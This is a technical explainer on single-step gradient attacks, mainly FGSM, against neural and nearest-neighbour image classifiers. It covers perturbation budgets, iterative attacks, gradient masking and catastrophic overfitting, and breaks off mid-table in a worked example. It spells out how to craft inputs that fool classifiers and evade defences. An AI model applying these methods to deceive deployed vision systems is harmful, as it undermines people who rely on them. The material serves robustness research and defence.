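# Single-step gradient attacks on nearest-neighbour and neural classifiers

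## Two ways to turn features into a label

Image classification means giving a picture one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most programs that do this are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. Their settings, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. In 2013 two research groups independently showed how to compute small changes to an input that make such a network give a wrong label, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute (NIST, 2025). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is among the methods that need the least computation to find such a change. It computes one gradient, which measures how the network's error changes with each pixel, and then shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the error.

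Replacing a neural network's trained output layer with a vote among stored labelled examples gives a nearest-neighbour classifier. Some researchers hoped that this classifier would be harder to fool. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) built a defence on the idea in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, and Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) attacked it in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*. Whether it is harder to fool depends a good deal on how each classifier gets from an image to a label.

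### The encoder and the neural head

The example here is a small classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A computer stores an image as a grid of integers from 0 to 255 (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026, *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, Stanford lecture slides). Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers.

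The encoder is the part of the network that turns those 3,072 numbers into a shorter list, say 64 numbers, called the feature vector. The space of all such vectors is the feature space. An encoder consists of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. Papernot and McDaniel describe the result as a series of increasingly abstract representations, with a simple linear rule being enough to separate the classes in the last one.

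That linear rule is the neural head. It has 64 weights and one offset for each of the ten classes, or 650 adjustable numbers in total. It computes each class's score by multiplying the features by that class's weights and adding up the products and the offset. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, with only three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The probabilities vary smoothly with the feature vector, so even a tiny change in the vector shifts them slightly.

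### Letting stored examples vote

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier keeps the encoder but discards the head. It runs the 50,000 training images through the encoder once and stores each feature vector with its label in a reference set. To classify a new image, it computes the image's feature vector, finds the *k* closest vectors in the reference set, and returns their most common label.

Statisticians call the nearest-neighbour rule non-parametric because its last stage has no fitted weights. It uses the stored data instead, and Sitawarin and Wagner treat the training set as "in some sense" equivalent to the weights of an ordinary model. In the example, 3.2 million stored numbers (50,000 vectors of 64) replace the head's 650 parameters. Adding or relabelling references changes the classifier without any retraining. Prediction takes more computation, since the plain version of the method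 compares every new image with every stored one. The encoder before the vote is still an ordinary trained network, and it is the same for both rules.

Which reference image is closest can depend on how distance is measured. Euclidean distance is the straight-line length between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it depends only on their directions, not their lengths. Suppose features had just two coordinates, the new image was at (1, 1), and the reference set held a cat at (3, 3) and a dog at (1, 0). The dog is closer by Euclidean distance, at 1 against 2.83, but the cat is closer by cosine distance because it lies in exactly the same direction as the new image.

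Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the disagreement between Euclidean and cosine distance. The squared Euclidean distance between unit vectors equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so both distances rank the references in the same order. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore write their formulas with Euclidean distance but run their DkNN experiments with cosine distance.

The number *k* sets how many of the nearest reference examples determine the label. With *k* = 1, only the nearest example counts, so one mislabelled or odd example can produce a wrong label. Larger values smooth the boundaries between class regions, according to lecture notes from the University of Illinois. No value is correct in general. In the Stanford slides, a *k* of about 7 works best on the example data, while Papernot and McDaniel chose 75 after a search.

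Many recent implementations also weight the votes. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) uses a common formula, giving a neighbour with cosine similarity *s* a weight of exp(*s*/0.07), so a neighbour at similarity 0.9 counts about four times as much as one at 0.8. Another variant, in *LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, averages over all references within a chosen radius, so their number varies.

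The use of distance explains only part of the difference between kNN and a neural head. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, writes a head and a simple distance rule in one notation, where *z* is the feature vector and *w* is a vector representing a class. Leaving out the offsets, the head picks the class with the largest inner product *z·w*, and the distance rule picks the class whose *w* is closest to *z*. The squared distance expands to ‖*z*‖² − 2*z·w* + ‖*w*‖². The term ‖*z*‖² is the same for every class. If all the *w* have equal length, ‖*w*‖² is too, and the two rules choose the same label when they use the same *w*. A kNN vote differs more from a head than this distance rule does, because each class has thousands of reference points and only the few nearest to the image count.

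### Pixels, one layer or several

A kNN vote can take place at different depths of a network, and results for one depth do not automatically carry over to another.

The oldest version skips the encoder and compares raw pixels. Li and colleagues show why this works poorly for photographs, using three altered copies of a portrait. One has parts blocked out, one is shifted by a single pixel and one is tinted, yet all three are the same pixel distance from the original. They say in their slides that nobody uses kNN with pixel distance. It works better on easy data such as MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, where Sitawarin and Wagner's pixel-based kNN labelled 95.74% of test images correctly, against 99.24% for a neural network.

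More commonly, the vote uses the output of one layer, usually a late one, as in the CIFAR-10 example. Researchers routinely use this kind of vote to evaluate encoders they have trained without labels. In *LocaLeJEPA*, Tandon, Borgi and colleagues (2026) froze such encoders and tested each with both a trained linear layer and a neighbour vote on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. For one mid-sized encoder, the linear layer reached 62.1% accuracy and a cosine-weighted vote among 20 neighbours reached 50.1%. The linear layer was more accurate for every encoder they tried, by roughly 8 to 14 percentage points. The same features can therefore give quite different accuracies even without an attack, and a comparison under attack has to account for that gap.

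Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), Papernot and McDaniel's method, collects the labels of the 75 training examples nearest to a new image at each layer. For each candidate label, it counts how many of the collected labels differ from it. It compares that count with the counts for a held-out group of labelled examples (750 for MNIST) and predicts the label whose count is least unusual. Counting disagreement across layers is meant to expose manipulated images, which may resemble one class in the early layers and another in the late ones.

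DkNN is about as accurate on clean images as the network alone. Papernot and McDaniel measured 99.1% for DkNN and 99.2% for the network on MNIST, and 90.9% and 90.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. These results don't show the large gap seen in the ImageNet figures, perhaps because these encoders were trained on the same labels that the neighbours vote with, though the datasets are also far easier.

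### Perturbations, budgets and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles an original but makes the model change its prediction. The difference between the two inputs is the perturbation. Researchers make "closely resembles" precise by setting a budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest perturbation they allow, measured in a stated norm. The two norms relevant here are the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value regardless of how many values change, and the l2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

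The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 (*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, 2025). Both assume pixel values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. The l-infinity budget therefore lets each value change by up to 8 on the original scale, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

Such changes are small but not always invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured perturbations of this size with LPIPS, a perceptual difference score on which higher means more visible, and found an average of 0.067. Re-saving the same image as a near-lossless JPEG scored 0.006, and cropping it by two pixels and resizing it scored 0.074. Close inspection revealed the change in a minority of images.

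A claim such as "robust at 0.5" is ambiguous unless it names the norm, because l-infinity and l2 budgets allow different changes. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255, the change has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, that l2 budget moves each value by only about 2.3/255, but an attacker may also use all of it to move a single value by half its range.

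The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, which for a kNN classifier includes the encoder's weights, the reference set, *k* and the distance. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge, and may only be able to submit images and see the answers. Such an attacker can use a transfer attack, which means computing a perturbation on a different model, often a substitute trained for the purpose, and trying it on the target. An intermediate case is to compute the perturbation against the neural head and try it on a neighbour vote that uses the same encoder. The perturbation is then based on the target's features but not on its decision rule.

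An adapted attack uses knowledge of the particular classifier or defence it targets. NIST calls these attacks "adaptive" and counts them as white-box. The category exists because defences have often looked strong against standard attacks and then failed against stronger ones. NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who circumvented 13 published defences with attacks designed for each. Surviving an attack designed for neural heads is therefore fairly weak evidence that a neighbour vote is robust.

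### Two measures of robustness

Researchers in this area report either robust accuracy or the average minimum perturbation. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may use any perturbation within a fixed budget. The average minimum perturbation is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, averaged over the images. *AttackBench* (2024) describes the corresponding attacks as different optimisation problems. A fixed-budget attack searches for the most confident wrong answer within the budget, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a wrong answer, which is harder to find.

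Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, connect robust accuracy and the mean smallest perturbation through a single curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. Robust accuracy at a chosen budget is the height of the curve there. The mean smallest perturbation is the whole area under the curve, if images that the model already gets wrong count as zero. The area does not determine the height at a given budget, and the two measures can rank classifiers in opposite orders.

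Suppose classifier A misclassifies half its images at a perturbation size of 0.1 and the other half only at 1.9, while classifier B misclassifies every image at 0.9. The mean perturbation needed to cause an error is larger for A, at 1.0 against 0.9. At a budget of 0.5, however, A classifies only 50% of its images correctly, while B classifies all of them correctly. At a budget of 1.0, A is still at 50% and B is at zero. The ranking of real models also depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places.

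Sitawarin and Wagner average perturbation size only over the images on which their attack succeeded, so the mean can be misleadingly small for an attack that succeeds only on the easiest images. Both measures also depend on how good the attack is. Failing to find a small perturbation does not prove that none exists, so measured robustness, of either kind, is an upper limit on true robustness.

A neighbour vote poses a more basic obstacle. As Sitawarin and Wagner explain, whether a reference gets a vote is a step function of the input. It changes only when that reference enters or leaves the nearest *k*, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. FGSM therefore has no usable gradient for choosing which way to move each pixel.

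## How the fast gradient sign method works, and where one step falls short

A neural head has a usable gradient because its class probabilities vary smoothly with the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used that gradient to build an attack that needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Their derivation assumes the loss is nearly linear in a small region around the image, and most of the attack's failures occur where that assumption is wrong.

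### From the loss to the sign of the gradient

The loss is the number that training reduces. For a softmax head it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. In the earlier three-class example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one. An attack that cut that class's probability to 0.10 would raise the loss to 2.30.

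The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes only the image. Let *L*(*x*) be the loss at image *x* with its true label, and let δ be the perturbation. The attacker wants the δ that makes *L*(*x* + δ) as large as possible while no entry of δ exceeds ε in size. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every network. FGSM solves an easier problem by replacing the loss with a linear approximation:

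*L*(*x* + δ) ≈ *L*(*x*) + *g*·δ

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss, with one entry for each pixel value. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, produces all 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image at once.

Since *L*(*x*) is fixed, the attacker only has to maximise *g*·δ, which is the sum *g*₁δ₁ + *g*₂δ₂ + … over all pixel values. Every δᵢ appears in just one term and has its own limit of ±ε, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. If *g*ᵢ is positive, the best δᵢ is +ε. If it is negative, the best δᵢ is −ε. The term then contributes ε|*g*ᵢ| in both cases, which gives the FGSM formula and the rise in loss that it predicts:

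δ = ε sign(*g*), with a predicted rise of ε(|*g*₁| + |*g*₂| + …) = ε‖*g*‖₁

The l1 norm of the gradient, ‖*g*‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Suppose an image has three pixel values, a gradient of (0.5, −2, 0.1) and a budget of 0.03. FGSM adds (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.03 × 2.6 = 0.078. The last pixel hardly affects the loss, but it still moves by the full 0.03 because, under an l-infinity budget, moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

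An l2 budget instead limits the total length of the perturbation across all pixels. The best perturbation of a given length points along the gradient, so the formula becomes δ = ε*g*/‖*g*‖₂ and the predicted rise is ε‖*g*‖₂. In the three-pixel example, an l2 budget of 0.03 gives a step of about (0.007, −0.029, 0.001), nearly all of it in the middle pixel, and a predicted rise of 0.062.

Both formulas push the image away from its true label without choosing a wrong one. A targeted attack picks a wrong label *t* and moves the image in the direction that lowers the loss for *t*, so the sign flips: δ = −ε sign(∇*L*(*x*, *t*)), where ∇*L*(*x*, *t*) is the gradient of the loss computed with *t* as the label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses the class with the lowest probability as *t*. This causes more serious mistakes on ImageNet, where an untargeted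 attack may only change the predicted label from one breed of dog to another.

Finally, the attacker clips the image, setting any pixel value outside the valid range to the nearest valid value. With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 250 can rise only to 255. Clipping can remove much of the attack's predicted effect. In an MNIST image, most of the background is pure black, and clipping cancels every decrease in those black pixels.

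### Many small changes in the same direction

The predicted rise is the sum of contributions from every pixel, so a barely visible perturbation can have a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues argued this using a linear score *w*·*x* with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε*mn*. The effect grows in proportion to *n*, while the l-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε.

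If the weights *w* for the difference between two class scores in a linear CIFAR-10 classifier have an average absolute value of 0.02, aligned changes to all 3,072 input values at the usual budget of 8/255 move the difference by 1.9. That would be enough to change the label in the three-class example, where the top class led by 1. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be only about 0.035 (for weights of equal size). The aligned perturbation shifts the difference about 55 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of 3,072.

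Random noise is a poor substitute for an adversarial perturbation, both in attacks and in training against them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random noise of ±ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, while many researchers at the time blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. Designers favour components such as the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, because networks made of nearly linear parts are easier to train. If so, an attack that is derived for a linear model and takes little compute should work on deep networks too.

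Their results fitted this prediction. With a budget of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, FGSM raised the error rate of a plain softmax classifier on MNIST to 99.9%. The 89.4% error rate above is for a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the sign of the gradient is the same everywhere, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. It raised the error rate of one such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

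These figures are mainly of historical interest. The perturbation budget was a quarter of the full pixel range, about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A budget this large is acceptable only because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white.

One of the comparisons involves a distance-based classifier, a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores an image by its distance from a learned centre. It misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of only 1.2% in its mistakes. This doesn't show that a distance rule can be both accurate and robust, because these shallow RBF networks generalised poorly and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions well.

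There is also evidence against the linear explanation. A ReLU network is exactly linear inside each of many small regions, and its slope changes at their boundaries. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, with more boundaries along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That seems too strong as a judgment of the attack, because a boundary may change the slope only slightly, and FGSM works as long as most of the important gradient signs stay right. But it does mean that the quality of the linear approximation has to be measured for each network.

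### Taking many steps: BIM and PGD

FGSM computes the gradient at the original image and uses it to take a single step to the edge of the perturbation budget. If the gradient changes direction along the way, some pixels move the wrong way. Iterative attacks correct this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each.

The basic iterative method (BIM) comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. It works as follows:

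1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every value so that it is within ε of the original and within 0–255.
5. Go back to the second step until the chosen number of steps is complete.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" sets the step size α to 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the most any pixel may change. When ε is 8, the attack takes 10 steps, which is enough to move a pixel to that limit with two steps left for small corrections.

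Projected gradient descent (PGD), as used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, runs the same loop as BIM but starts at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image. Projection, the general form of the clipping step, replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For an l-infinity budget, this is the same pixel-by-pixel clipping as in BIM. For an l2 budget, it shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. Because the start is random, an attacker can run PGD several times on one image and keep the most damaging result.

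A made-up example with two pixels shows what the extra gradients correct. Let *a* and *b* be the changes to the pixels, in units of the budget, so that each must stay between −1 and 1. Suppose the rise in loss is 2*a* + *b* − 3*ab*. At the original image the gradient is (2, 1), so FGSM moves both pixels up by the full budget and predicts a rise of 3. The actual rise at (1, 1) is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, and the attack has achieved nothing. BIM with steps of half the budget does much better:

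| Step | *a* | *b* | Rise in loss | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | (2, 1) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | (2, −2) |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 3 | (3.5, −2) |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 | (5, −2) |

After one step the gradient for *b* has changed sign, so BIM moves that pixel back the other way. The third step would take *a* to 1.5, but clipping brings it back to 1. The final rise of 4 is the largest possible within the budget.

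The advantage of iterated attacks over FGSM varies across real networks. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM caused errors on 63% to 69% of images at budgets from 2 to 32, while an iterated attack aimed at the lowest-probability class caused errors on more than 99%. The gap is smaller for networks that have learned real robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD images and tested it at a budget of 8. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Even for this network, testing with FGSM alone would have overstated robust accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with 20-step PGD.

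More steps and restarts eventually stop helping. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This suggests that PGD usually gets near the worst loss that any gradient-based attack would find, though they say that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist.

### Curvature and saturation

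The two-pixel attack fails because a linear approximation leaves out the −3*ab* term. In general, the first term it leaves out is ½δᵀ*H*δ, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient changes as the pixel values change. This term grows with the square of the perturbation's length. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget, so its perturbation has the greatest Euclidean length that an l-infinity budget permits, and curvature can cause the largest error in the prediction.

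Even on ordinary networks, a single gradient step can raise the loss much less than an iterative attack does. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet images. On average, a single step reached only 19% of the loss from an iterative attack. It still fooled the network on most images, because an attack only needs to change the label, not maximise the loss.

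Saturation is a separate problem, caused by rounding. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the class scores is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry. In the three-class example it is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). As the network becomes more confident, all of these numbers shrink towards zero. FGSM uses only signs, so the shrinking matters only when rounding turns an entry into exactly zero. Computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits. Once the true class leads by a score of about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1 and its entry in the gradient becomes 0, so the step is no longer chosen to lower the true class's score. At leads of roughly 100, the other entries round to zero as well, and FGSM returns the image unchanged because the sign of zero is zero.

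An attacker can avoid saturation by using a loss based on the gap between class scores, which softmax does not flatten. Mądry and colleagues tested such an attack on their CIFAR-10 network. It reduced accuracy to 46.8%, while 20-step PGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 45.8%, so saturation was evidently not protecting that network.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a model's gradients are useless for finding them. A neighbour vote is an extreme case, since FGSM applied directly to it would leave every image unchanged, and accuracy under attack would equal clean accuracy. That result clearly wouldn't show robustness, but masking is harder to notice in a neural network.

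Networks can learn gradient masking from adversarial training, which trains them on perturbed inputs so that they resist them. Ideally, each training image would carry the worst perturbation within the budget. Using a single gradient step instead takes much less computation, but the network can then reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, or it can develop a loss surface so sharply curved near the images that the single step produces a harmless perturbation.

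Tramèr and colleagues tested which of these had happened in a version of Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks. They attacked it and an ordinary copy on 10,000 ImageNet test images, with a budget of 16/256 and the lowest-probability class as the target. One of their attacks spent half the budget on a random move before computing its only gradient. Another used perturbations from a different network, Inception v4. The error rates were:

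| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random move, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One gradient step computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Adding a random step before the one-step attack raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, so the network was not truly robust, even though it seemed almost immune to the one-step attack alone. The random step also did more damage than an additional gradient step, so the gradient at the original image gave a less useful direction than a random one. Perturbations from Inception v4 harmed the trained network more than its own perturbations did, whereas the ordinary network was harmed more by its own.

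The masked network's average gradient was 0.17, larger than the ordinary network's 0.10, so its loss surface was not flat. But the gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction, and the share of the attainable loss that one step reached fell from 19% to 7%.

### Label leaking

FGSM images are sometimes easier to classify than clean ones. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM images, it correctly labelled 76.6% of clean ImageNet images but 88.7% of FGSM images with a budget of 8, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image contains information about that label, and a network trained on such patterns can learn to use it. The effect disappeared when the attack used the lowest-probability class instead of the true label, which supports this explanation. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4%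 on perturbed ones.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels, so the true label being encoded in the perturbation can't be the whole explanation. In its experiments, for budgets between about 1 and 4 grey levels, moving in the FGSM direction could lower the loss of a network trained on one-step attacks. Curvature in the loss would produce this, and both mechanisms may operate together.

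The apparent robustness, whatever its cause, did not extend to iterative attacks. The network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on lowest-probability-class images kept 74.5% accuracy against the one-step attack at a budget of 8. Against the iterated version of the same attack it kept 3.0%, only slightly more than the 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training. They recommended against evaluating robustness with FGSM or any other attack that uses the true label. Replacing the true label with the network's own prediction removes the leak but does not prevent masking.

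### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can also work for a while and then fail within a single epoch (one pass through the training images). Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. The network still resists FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD drops to about zero.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded the collapse while training ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a budget of 8/255. At around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and test accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. Alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear in that region. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image had become nearly unrelated to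 the gradients around it.

Before the collapse, FGSM was a good attack on this network, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Afterwards, FGSM produced harmless perturbations. Training on them was much like training on clean images, so the training loss did nothing to reverse the collapse.

Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point often prevented the collapse, and suggested that it did so by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running 10-step PGD but pushing every pixel change to exactly +ε or −ε, as FGSM does. Training on these less varied perturbations gave 50.6% accuracy under PGD, the same as ordinary PGD training, so variety was apparently not responsible for preventing the collapse.

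They proposed that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and shorter perturbations suffer less from curvature. Training with plain FGSM gave 36.4% accuracy under PGD with the full step of 8/255 and 45.4% with a step of 7/255, close to the 45.6% reached with a random start. All three runs were stopped early, before any collapse could affect the results. A random start failed completely at a budget of 10/255, and Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that in a longer run it only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

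Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with one layer and four filters, which are small patterns of weights that slide over the image. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deeper networks, so they added a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. This prevented the collapse at every budget they tried on CIFAR-10, but made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM.

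### Single-step training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still work on single-step training because it saves a lot of computation. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, describe PGD training as the de facto standard that faster methods are meant to match with less computation. *SORA* (2026) groups remedies for the collapse by strategy, such as adding randomness to the perturbations or adapting the step size during training. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a newer variant that sets a different budget for each image according to the network's confidence.

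Explanations of the collapse are less settled than the remedies for it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a trigger pattern planted in its training data. The FGSM perturbation would be the trigger, which fits well with label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. This loss could equally be a consequence of the collapse or a cause.

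Pan (2026) gives the most detailed record of the event so far in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Accuracy under 10-step PGD, measured once per epoch, fell from 45% to 0.5% between consecutive epochs. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 25 batches, where a batch is the small group of images used for one weight update. The fall took only 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, so training would have seemed to be going well if judged by clean accuracy alone.

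A short iterative attack also did not reveal the collapse. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under the 10-step version collapsed. Pan suggests that saturation can contribute to this, because very confident outputs create a flat region where short attacks stall but longer ones eventually succeed.

Pan's remedy uses a running average of the weights, which stayed robust during the event. If accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value, the method resets the weights to the running average. Pan combined this with a loss that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights and 37.28% for plain FGSM training. The combined method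 took about an hour to train, compared with two hours for PGD training.

None of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but as Pan points out, four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights drift too. Single-step training can now come close to multi-step training on this benchmark, but the method still needs an iterative attack to detect failures.

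### What an FGSM result is worth

FGSM remains useful because it needs only one gradient per image. The PGD test that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used, with 50 steps and 10 restarts, needs 500. This makes FGSM practical inside a training loop and as a first check on a new model. Attackers also still use it for transfer attacks, since one-step perturbations sometimes transfer to other models better than iterated ones.

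If FGSM changes the label within the budget, the model is not robust on that image, and no further attack is necessary. A failed attack is inconclusive, because the image may be safe or the gradient may have changed direction, vanished or pointed the wrong way. Mądry and colleagues warned in 2017 that "FGSM-only evaluations are not fully reliable", and later training results have greatly strengthened the evidence for this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's collapsed network had 86.7% accuracy against FGSM and none against a stronger attack.

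FGSM results are more informative when compared with those of other attacks. A model's apparent robustness is suspect if its accuracy is higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, if adding a random step makes the attack much stronger, or if perturbations computed on another network reduce its accuracy more than those computed on the model itself. A large gap between accuracy under FGSM and under a long PGD run is also a warning sign, though a moderate gap is normal even for a robust network. FGSM accuracies for nearest-neighbour votes call for even more caution, because the gradient usually comes from a neural head that takes no part in the decision.

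## How a small input change reorders nearest neighbours

An attacker can't get a useful gradient from a neighbour vote, but can get one from the distances that determine the vote, because they change smoothly as the feature vector moves. A classifier that uses only the nearest reference (1-NN) changes its label when a reference with a different label becomes closer than the current nearest one. The attacker can therefore use the gradient of the difference between these two distances.

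### The neighbour gap

Let *z* be the feature vector of an image, *a* the nearest reference with the right label and *b* the nearest reference with a wrong one. The neighbour gap *D* is the squared distance to *b* minus the squared distance to *a*. A 1-NN prediction is right while *D* is positive and flips when *D* falls below zero. Expanding the squares gives

*D* = |*z* − *b*|² − |*z* − *a*|² = 2*z*·(*a* − *b*) + |*b*|² − |*a*|²

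The two |*z*|² terms cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. For a fixed pair *a* and *b*, 1-NN in feature space is therefore a linear classifier with weights 2(*a* − *b*). Its boundary is the flat surface halfway between the two references, and *z* lies a distance *D*/(2|*a* − *b*|) from it.

The attacker controls pixels, not features. The link between them is the encoder's Jacobian *J*, a table that holds the rate of change of every feature with respect to every pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 example it has 64 rows and 3,072 columns. A small perturbation δ moves the features by about *J*δ, so it lowers *D* by about 2(*b* − *a*)·*J*δ, which equals 2*J*ᵀ(*b* − *a*)·δ. This is the same problem that FGSM solves, with *J*ᵀ(*b* − *a*) in place of the gradient of the loss. Under an l-infinity budget the best step is

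δ = ε sign(*J*ᵀ(*b* − *a*)), with a predicted fall in *D* of 2ε‖*J*ᵀ(*b* − *a*)‖₁

Once the attacker has found *a* and *b*, backpropagation computes *J*ᵀ(*b* − *a*) in one backward pass through the encoder, so the step needs about as much computation as FGSM. The prediction can still be wrong, because the encoder is not linear and because *a* and *b* may stop being the nearest references during the step.

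### A worked example with one feature

Suppose the encoder produces a single feature by adding up all 3,072 pixel values with weights of +0.001 or −0.001. The right-class reference is at *a* = 0, the wrong-class reference is at *b* = 1, and the image is at *z* = 0.45. The gap is 0.55² − 0.45² = 0.1, so the prediction is right. Here *J*ᵀ(*b* − *a*) is just the list of weights, and its l1 norm is 3.072. If no pixel is close enough to black or white for clipping to matter, the perturbations have these effects:

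| Perturbation | *z* | Distance to *a* | Distance to *b* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
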